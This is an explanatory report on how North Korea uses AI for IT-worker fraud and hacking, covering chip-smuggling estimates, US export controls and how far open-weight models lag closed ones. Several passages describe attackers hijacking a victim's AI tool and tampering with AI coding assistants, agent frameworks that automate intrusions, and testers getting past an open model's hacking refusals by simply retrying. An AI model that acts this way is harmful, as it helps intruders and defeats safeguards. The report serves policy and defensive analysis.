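By March 2026 the IT workers were using AI at every stage of the fraud. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how AI helped them invent identities and keep the jobs they won. The Insider's *Microsoft* reports that they used software to disguise their accents in interviews and to put their own faces on stolen identity documents, and that Microsoft had earlier blocked 3,000 email accounts belonging to such workers.

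Greg Schlomer of Microsoft (2026) said on a company podcast that North Korea's IT workers had adopted AI first. One group, Jasper Sleet, had thousands of operators in loosely connected cells, and each cell could choose its own tools. He thought the hacking groups closer to the intelligence services, such as Jade Sleet, were more bureaucratic and probably couldn't experiment as freely.

On 29 October 2026 Microsoft published a report that sorted eight North Korean groups into four stages of AI adoption. It put Jade Sleet and two groups of IT workers, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, in the top stage, where AI is part of all a group's work. Four groups were one stage below. Emerald Sleet, from the 2024 disclosure, made more limited use of AI, according to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026).

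Most of Microsoft's examples are about speed. Between 8 and 12 June, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies. In August and September another group, Onyx Sleet, made more than 100 malicious documents for South Korean targets, dozens of them within minutes. Microsoft responded with detection rules for its security products and advice on spotting false job applicants.

According to OKDiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte*, Microsoft didn't say in its report how many organisations the groups had broken into or how much money they had made. It qualified most of its findings with "probably" and said that people still direct the operations.

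Much of the press coverage focused on the fact that Onyx Sleet and a group called Pearl Sleet had begun to use ARTEX, an openly published program written for companies that want to test their own defences. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the intrusion. Microsoft had seen the two groups use it only since late October, so the evidence was a few days old. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), a group aligned with the Chinese state carried out the most striking ARTEX attack, going from picking a target to privileged access in under three hours. The program uses familiar techniques and makes a lot of noise, which helps defenders notice it.

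### Jobs at AI companies

The IT workers could bring home knowledge of AI that is more useful than their wages. The February 2026 study by 38 North describes a North Korean who befriended a recruiter in Florida and, through that recruiter, got an interview with an organisation that works on AI. During the interview, the worker copied the live subtitles into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in hiring the worker that same day, all for jobs in AI development.

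A programmer inside such a company can learn how its engineers prepare data and how they train, test and run a model, much of which never appears in published papers. The programmer may also be able to copy code, data or the model itself, and to use the employer's rented chips. According to the study, most workers just earn money, while a few are allowed to steal intellectual property and sometimes extort the employer afterwards. The study suggests that Research Center 227, the military intelligence unit for AI, and similar units combine these skills with work done in North Korea.

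There isn't much evidence that this has happened on any scale. The story of the interview comes from an unpublished analysis of March 2025, and the study doesn't report whether the worker got a job. In Anthropic's data, the largest share of the work was building web pages. The two accounts are also in tension, because a worker who pastes in Claude's answers without understanding them won't learn much about machine learning. Stealing files takes less understanding, and one success at the right company would be enough.

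### Wages and thefts

In October 2025, the eleven governments of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team said in their second report that North Korea had stolen or fraudulently obtained billions of dollars through hacking and IT work to pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. They tied much of this activity to organisations already under UN sanctions, including the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The 38 North study is more careful about where the money goes, and says some of the IT workers' income also pays for ports and other infrastructure.

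The workers bring in less money than cryptocurrency theft, which is growing. According to The Insider, the US Justice Department put the workers' individual salaries at up to $300,000 a year and their total in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The United States, Japan and South Korea put the 2024 cryptocurrency thefts at about $659 million. In January 2026, the US State Department said that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in the three months after the monitoring team's report, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion (O'Kane, 2026, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*). That implies about $1.6 billion in thefts before the report came out. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, also estimated about $2 billion for the year, but the two totals may not be independent because the monitoring team uses information from private companies.

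One theft, from the exchange Bybit, accounts for $1.5 billion of Chainalysis's figure. Investigators have seen the most AI use in far smaller operations. In April 2026 the security firm Expel described a North Korean group that used ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI programming tool, to write malicious software. Between January and March the group collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 developers' computers. The wallets held at most $12 million, and Expel couldn't confirm that the group had emptied them all.

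Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, said that few of the many IT workers North Korea sends abroad are highly skilled, and that AI lets the less skilled ones run successful campaigns. This supports a milder version of Anthropic's claim. AI seems to have given North Korea more competent thieves, while a few expert teams still bring in most of the money.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, roughly three times what North Korea stole in all of 2025. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, Futurism reported in November.

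In a passage about AI that acts on its own, Kim Sang-bae cites the theft as a demonstration of how potent North Korean cyberattacks have become. Ori Segal, a security executive, disagrees about AI's role. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), he pointed out that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance. He thought the tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI.

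Kim is right that the theft shows great skill, but he offers no evidence that the thieves' own AI contributed to it. Segal shows that they didn't need AI, but they could still have used it. TraderTraitor is the US government's name for the group Microsoft calls Jade Sleet. Four months before the theft, that group was running fake recruitment campaigns at a speed that Microsoft attributed to generative AI, so AI may well have helped with the sham interviews.

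The group's record still supports Segal on the main point. The FBI also blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft of February 2025, a year before Schlomer described Jade Sleet as too bureaucratic to adopt AI quickly. The group stole $1.5 billion in that theft with little or no help from AI, so AI isn't needed to explain its later thefts. The new risk is that intruders can take over a victim's own AI tools, some of which have broad access to company systems. Google described a similar case in November 2026, in which a suspected North Korean group had tampered with cryptocurrency firms' AI programming assistants, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

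The stolen money could help North Korea get access to AI, however the thieves took it. At around $30,000 per chip, one per cent of $6.3 billion would buy about 2,000 H100s. The thieves will lose some of the money in laundering it, and the newspaper that printed Kim's column has reported a US move to seize $1.2 billion. Even so, lack of money is no longer the main obstacle to North Korea getting chips.

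### What the companies can't see

These disclosures are the best evidence that North Koreans use advanced AI, because they come from people who can see the accounts or the hacked computers. They can't show how much use goes unnoticed. A North Korean worker employed by a Western company may use that company's AI subscription, and the provider would then see only a business customer. When a group runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI provider can see the use.

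None of the disclosures described here reports that North Koreans used a foreign model to design weapons or plan military operations, but this is weak evidence that they haven't. A missile engineer who asks about control theory looks like a student, and a state that hides its weapons work from satellites has good reason to keep it off American websites. Foreign companies are most likely to catch the North Korean criminals and spies who target foreigners, because those people have to work on foreign networks.

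### Whether blocking accounts works

Anthropic reports that a hacking group opened four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. The group infects software developers' computers through fake job interviews, and it used internet addresses and domains that other security researchers had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated checks immediately banned two of the accounts. The group abandoned the other two, and it never sent a request from any of the four. But the campaign went on to develop new malicious software and, according to outside researchers whom Anthropic cites, compromised more than 140 victims.

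North Koreans were still using ChatGPT after OpenAI's bans of February 2025. Genians reported one group using it that September, and Expel found another in 2026. These may not have been the people OpenAI banned, but North Koreans could evidently still get accounts.

Blocking a whole country doesn't seem to work much better. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, yet in October 2026 it banned Russian propagandists who had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which make users appear to be somewhere else, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A North Korean living in China with a stolen identity can do the same.

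Price could be another barrier. In September 2026, Google named the cost of the best models and of computing power as one of the main obstacles for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). That can't be much of an obstacle to a state that steals billions, and stolen access is also sold on a black market. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts, run AI models at the victims' expense and resell the access. In the worst cases, the bill reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. Google didn't tie those cases to North Korea, but a buyer with cryptocurrency would have little trouble using such a market.

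Bans do hinder users. Steve Miller, who leads Google's work on AI threats, said attackers who run into obstacles try new ways round them and don't always succeed. But a company that closes an account can no longer watch what its owner does. The most useful figures would be how many banned operators come back and how soon, but none of these disclosures includes them. Without them, the evidence shows only that bans interrupt users careless enough to be recognised.

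Even that effect may shrink. ARTEX can work with almost any language model, including ones stripped of their safeguards, so Microsoft warned that no single provider's controls can contain it, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). A group that loses one account can connect ARTEX to another company's model. It could also run a model on its own computers, and in August 2026 Genians found that Kimsuky had already installed the software to do that, according to NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Develop AI Tools To Automate Cyberattacks*.

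## What smuggling estimates show about chip controls

A group that runs a model on its own computers needs chips, and American law forbids anyone to send advanced ones to North Korea. The most detailed estimates of chip smuggling concern China, the main target of the American rules and the likeliest place for a North Korean buyer to look. These estimates don't cover chips entering North Korea, but they give an idea of how much gets through when demand is strong and of the size of the grey market next door.

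### How the rules work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which AI chips to control based mainly on their speed. It measures speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

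Sellers need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security to send chips above its performance limit to restricted countries. The bureau reviews some applications with a "presumption of denial", which in practice means refusal, and others case by case. The rules also cover chips made for Nvidia in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. Sellers have to check their customers, but a "knowledge" standard limits their liability if the chips end up elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

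The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The bureau restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20, which has needed a licence since April 2025. That August the bureau approved H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups and put North Korea, China and Russia in the most restricted one. The Trump administration never enforced it.

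These changes made little direct difference to North Korea, which was already under a near-total embargo. They did affect how many advanced chips there are in China, and so how many a North Korean buyer might find there.

### H200 sales and the bills in Congress

In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second-best chip, the H200. In return the US government takes 25 per cent, which it collects as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

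The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the number that American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubted that the US government could check much of this once the chips were in China. They cited an estimate that the policy would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

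*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. One reason may be that Beijing has told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", as CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

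In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule on rented computing power. Until then, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it couldn't lawfully import. The rule requires a licence to send chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in restricted countries, including North Korea (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

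Congress wants to tighten chip controls further. In early December 2026 the last lawmakers whose agreement was needed accepted three chip bills as part of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the three will probably become law. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A version that lawmakers circulated in November would have made the ban permanent. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the stock.

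The Remote Access Security Act, which isn't one of the three, would let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips when that use could seriously threaten American security. The House of Representatives passed it early in 2026. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described it as passed only by the House.

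The Chip Security Act would be the most relevant to North Korea, since it deals with chips diverted after a lawful sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method. A server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds comes from a chip no more than 400 kilometres away. Early versions are accurate to a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran, who warn of ambiguity near borders. Pyongyang is only about 100 miles from the Chinese border city of Dandong, so the method might not show which of the two cities a chip is in. A disconnected chip can't reply. The missing reply would alert investigators, but if the chip were in North Korea, they couldn't go there to look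 for it.

### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, is the fullest count of smuggled chips and covers shipments to China up to the end of 2025. It estimates the quantity in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on the market inside China. Diversion is the movement of lawfully sold chips to a buyer whom the rules exclude.

Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, leaving out those that had clearly failed. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips. Many are newer and more powerful than the H100, so the total is 282,000 H100-equivalents, given in its summary as "nearly 300,000". Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of that total. Supermicro, an American server maker whose staff prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, accounts for 141,000. Megaspeed, a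 data centre company in Singapore, accounts for 111,000.

Neither case is settled. The Supermicro indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers went to China, and that most of what the front company ordered went there too. The evidence in Megaspeed's case is that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that nobody inspected.

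Epoch AI therefore discounts the list before scaling it up to account for undetected smuggling. It treats the reporting as about 80 per cent accurate. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that Megaspeed's share could be as low as zero. Its central guess is that the known cases are a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (an endnote puts the upper end at 60). The guess draws on research that puts detection at about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI thinks fraud is a better model than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier deals too.

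This gives 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the model in effect counts fewer than half of the alleged chips as having arrived. The discounts lower the estimate and the scaling up raises it, but the data don't determine the size of either.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US government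 was blocking the H20, because the Financial Times had found one dealer who sold almost $400 million of chips in that time. It then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and arrives at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's, roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide more computing power than all the chips China had bought legally or made itself.

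The combined range is narrower than either of the original ranges, which makes it look more certain than it is. Combining two estimates cancels some of the error only if their errors have different causes. Here the two estimates share several cases, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI acknowledges that the median also rises for a purely statistical reason, because averaging two skewed distributions pushes it up.

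Other estimates are lower but of similar size. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's market model also builds on the think tank's, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. They differ mostly in the mix of chips, with Epoch AI's estimate including more of the powerful Blackwells.

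C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit, uses public records to investigate illicit trade. In Chinese government documents, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In trade data, it found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. These sums are far smaller than Epoch AI's, and C4ADS thinks they almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips that a document names. The findings do confirm that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions in small lots. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each, so the ban hadn't made them very expensive for these buyers.

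### What the prosecutions have achieved

American authorities have stopped some shipments and punished a few companies, but the biggest case is still open. In March 2026 they arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, over the $2.5 billion scheme. He pleaded not guilty, and the government didn't charge the company (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In Florida, prosecutors said that one group had got 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that agents had disrupted two other attempts, one involving ten supercomputers and the other 50 H200s. According to Epoch AI, a plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

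Sellers' own checks stopped at least one very large order. Three people accused by prosecutors in March 2026 had allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, and then 500 more. One company's compliance controls stopped the first order, and the second also failed. This is good evidence that customer checks can work on orders that large, which attract attention by themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an order for ten servers.

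The penalties are large enough to matter to a company. In the year to May 2026, the bureau announced almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology that went illegally to China. Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, accounts for $252 million of that, twice the value of what it shipped. In another case, the design software company Cadence admitted that its staff had transferred chip design technology to a Chinese military university. American officials believe the university uses it to build supercomputers that help simulate nuclear explosions.

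The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement is. Commerce Department agents had investigated the company for months when the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026, almost four weeks after The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds counts at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

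### What 660 chips could do

Neither Epoch AI nor C4ADS offers evidence that any smuggled chips went on from China to North Korea, and the graphics cards listed in North Korean papers are much older models. As an illustration, if one in a thousand of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled had gone on to North Korea, it would have received 660 (290 to 1,600 across Epoch AI's range). The 2,000-chip order that a Chinese dealer described to The New York Times was about three times as big.

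An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use for training. In practice a training run gets perhaps 30 per cent of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then:

660 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations

| Training run | Operations | Time needed on 660 H100s |
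|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 18 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 years |
| Largest runs of 2025 | around 5 × 10²⁶ | 80 years |

The figures for GPT-3 and Llama come from their developers, and the last row is an outside estimate. By this arithmetic, North Korea could not train anything near the best models of 2026, even with several thousand chips running for a year.

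The DeepSeek row is the worrying one because the model was among the best open-weight models of its day. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 660 H100s would supply in about six months. But that figure leaves out the experiments through which its engineers learned how to do the final run, and a North Korean paper on a scaled-down GPT-2 reflects far less experience. Repeating the run would also be an odd use of scarce chips, since anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 or a better successor for free.

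Running a finished model is a much more likely use. The 660 chips would fill about 83 servers, each able to run a copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 and answer dozens of requests at a time. Together they could serve a few thousand people or automated agents at once, so hackers and IT workers could do much of their work without an account at an American company. Fine-tuning a model on military data would take a small part of the capacity.

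The other requirements are modest. At 10 kilowatts each, 83 servers draw about 830 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to roughly one megawatt, as much as 800 American homes use. North Korea has chronic power cuts, but it keeps its weapons plants running, and a diesel generator the size of a shipping container can supply a megawatt. Three of the dealers on Epoch AI's list charged around $50,000 per chip. At that price, 660 chips cost $33 million, and the Binance theft brought in almost 200 times as much.

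### Russia as a test

Russia is a useful check on this because it has been under an embargo on advanced chips since 2022 and is much easier to observe than North Korea. In the best-known leak, reported by Bloomberg from trade data in October 2024, an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers of a type built for AI between April and August, worth about $300 million. Each server holds eight Nvidia or AMD chips, so if all of them were full, Russia got nearly 8,900 chips in five months through one company. That is more than 13 times the 660 in the example. The price was about $270,000 per server, close to what lawful buyers were paying, but declared values can be inaccurate and the final buyer may have paid more.

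Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, published a model of about 700 billion parameters in November 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. So an embargoed state can get enough computing power to build a large model, but the best American and Chinese models have stayed well ahead. It is hard to say how much of this gap the embargo caused, since many of Russia's engineers left after the invasion of Ukraine and the war takes much of the state's money. Russia also had chips from before 2022, including about 1,600 A100s in a supercomputer that the internet company Yandex built in 2021.

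The embargo has been least effective against cheap parts. Gerut reports that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72 per cent of them to the United States. They included parts of the Kh-101 cruise missile. Many are ordinary microcontrollers and signal processors of the kind mass-produced for cars and household goods. The American export control law of 2018 states that controls on widely available goods are generally less effective when only one country imposes them. A drone that recognises its target needs hardware closer to these parts than to an H100, so chip controls have little chance of keeping that kind of AI from North Korea.

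Russian companies also trade with India, Turkey and the Gulf states, and no UN resolution forbids that trade, while North Korea can hardly place an order under its own name anywhere. Russia's experience suggests that a state with money and willing trading partners can get thousands of advanced chips, but that doesn't mean Russia would pass any on, since it is short of them itself.

### A large buyer and a small one

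People who think the controls work can point to China's chip shortage. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, reproduces Stanford figures in which American companies' chips made up 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. China's Huawei had a small but growing share. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay black-market prices if Chinese chips were as good. CSIS cites a projection that Chinese-made chips would make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but some of that growth reflects Beijing's pressure on buyers.

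If the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's, then China had about 9 per cent of the world's stock, smuggled chips included. That is very little for the world's second-largest economy, whose government has made AI a national priority. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100. So if the 880,000 chips that Washington had licensed for export by May 2026 were mostly H200s and had all gone to China, they would have added more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the smuggling up to then.

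By contrast, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread, that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and that small, specialized models matter more and more. Its main example is DeepSeek. But DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the first controls, so the example mostly shows a gap in the 2022 rule. The paper does concede that the controls limit what Chinese companies can do. The American Action Forum reaches a similar view from the Cold War, when Western controls delayed rivals' access to technology without preventing it. It concludes that policymakers should expect controls to slow China but not stop it, which seems right.

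This carries over poorly to North Korea, which needs far fewer chips than China. Delay hurts China because its companies are competing with American ones, but a North Korean ministry that wants to run a downloaded model loses little if its chips are two generations old. China needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so a black-market premium costs it billions, and the schemes that supply it grow large enough for prosecutors to notice. A premium of $20,000 per chip on 660 chips comes to about $13 million. Epoch AI expects a fairly high detection rate because one arrest exposes a long run of earlier deals, but that reasoning also applies poorly to a buyer who orders once or twice.

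Even the November rule requires a foreign data centre to get a licence only once its chips reach a combined TPP of 12 million, and the 660 chips total about 10.5 million. The American embargo separately forbids dealings with North Korean customers of any size, but a data centre below the limit has one less reason to find out who its customer really is.

North Korea's small size and notoriety also make it harder to obtain smuggled chips. A Chinese company can hide among thousands of lawful ones, but a dealer who suspects that a buyer is North Korean has to worry about American sanctions and the dealer's own government. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled systems, so failed parts are hard to replace. China is also short of chips, so North Korean buyers must compete with Chinese ones for servers. These obstacles raise the price and make North Korea less likely to succeed, though nobody has measured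 by how much.

The United States doesn't control the last step, from China to North Korea. According to Epoch AI, Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of smuggled chips inside China, so they can be sold openly there. Sending them on to North Korea would breach Security Council Resolution 2397 of 2017, which bars every state from supplying the country with machinery and electrical equipment, including servers and chips. Eighty-three servers would fit in a few lorries, and Chinese customs officers on the Yalu River are in the best position to stop them.

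## Open models and government control of model access

A buyer who got 660 chips into North Korea would still need a model to run on them, but could download one for free. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in the summer of 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Downloading it over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection takes about three and a half hours, and the files fit on a pocket-sized drive.

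Moonshot can't withdraw the model. A company that keeps a model's parameters, also called weights, on its own servers can monitor what users ask, close accounts, tighten safeguards and withdraw the model. Developers who publish the weights permanently lose these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the British government's AI Security Institute. Moonshot could delete its download page, but existing copies would still work without any connection to the company, and their owners could make more. Courts can enforce a licence that forbids military use only against people they can reach.

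Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo this with a little further training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by trying the same task a few more times.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and on general tests they trail the best closed models on sale by two to six months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured the delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He compared the date each open model's weights came out with the release date of an earlier closed model that had scored as high on a fixed index. Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had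 released 64 days earlier. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was the best open model, with 337 points, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

The delay hasn't shrunk steadily. By Raschka's method, it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its own index, estimated an average delay of three months in October 2025. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks a model can finish. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

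All of these figures may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates a model's scores. Using a model to hack an unfamiliar network is more like a private test, so the longer gap is probably the better guide for North Korean use.

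The measurements are also most detailed for hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured delays of six to ten months.

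In tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The testers judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had given it a way in. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so a real bank would be harder to attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading models on hacking, according to the summaries in its *Open-weight models*.

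The same page describes an experiment closer to what North Korean groups do. Software companies often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the fixed version, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox. For six releases, it produced an attack that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. A group that already poses as a recruiter and sends links to programmers could use such an attack immediately.

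### What fits on which hardware

The graphics cards named in North Korean papers set a limit on which of these models their owners can run, and the limit is easy to work out. A chip has to hold the model's parameters in its memory, and developers can round each parameter to fewer bits to save space. Since a byte has eight bits:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, a common choice that reduces accuracy somewhat. The RTX 2070 has 8 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at the same precision, or 32 Tesla P100 cards with 16 GB each. Models also need working memory for the text they are handling, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

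| Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Cards needed for the weights alone | What a model of this size can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 RTX 2070 | Translate, summarise, draft emails and short programs, with frequent factual errors |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 P100, with almost no room to spare | Answer exam questions about as well as the best closed models of a year earlier |
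| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 32 P100s or 7 H100s | Write and test software over many steps |
| About 3 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,560 GB | 98 P100s or 20 H100s | Get about halfway through an attack on a simulated company network |

The second row is based on Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that the best open models for a single consumer card trailed the best closed models by a year or less. The best consumer cards then had 32 GB of memory, four times as much as an RTX 2070. Mozilla's more recent comparison, as Tom's Hardware reports it, shows a steep drop in scores on smaller hardware. On a general index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 40, 23 points below. Even a single chip can be very large. Inkling-Small, an example Tom's Hardware gives, needs 180 GB, more than twice what an H100 has.

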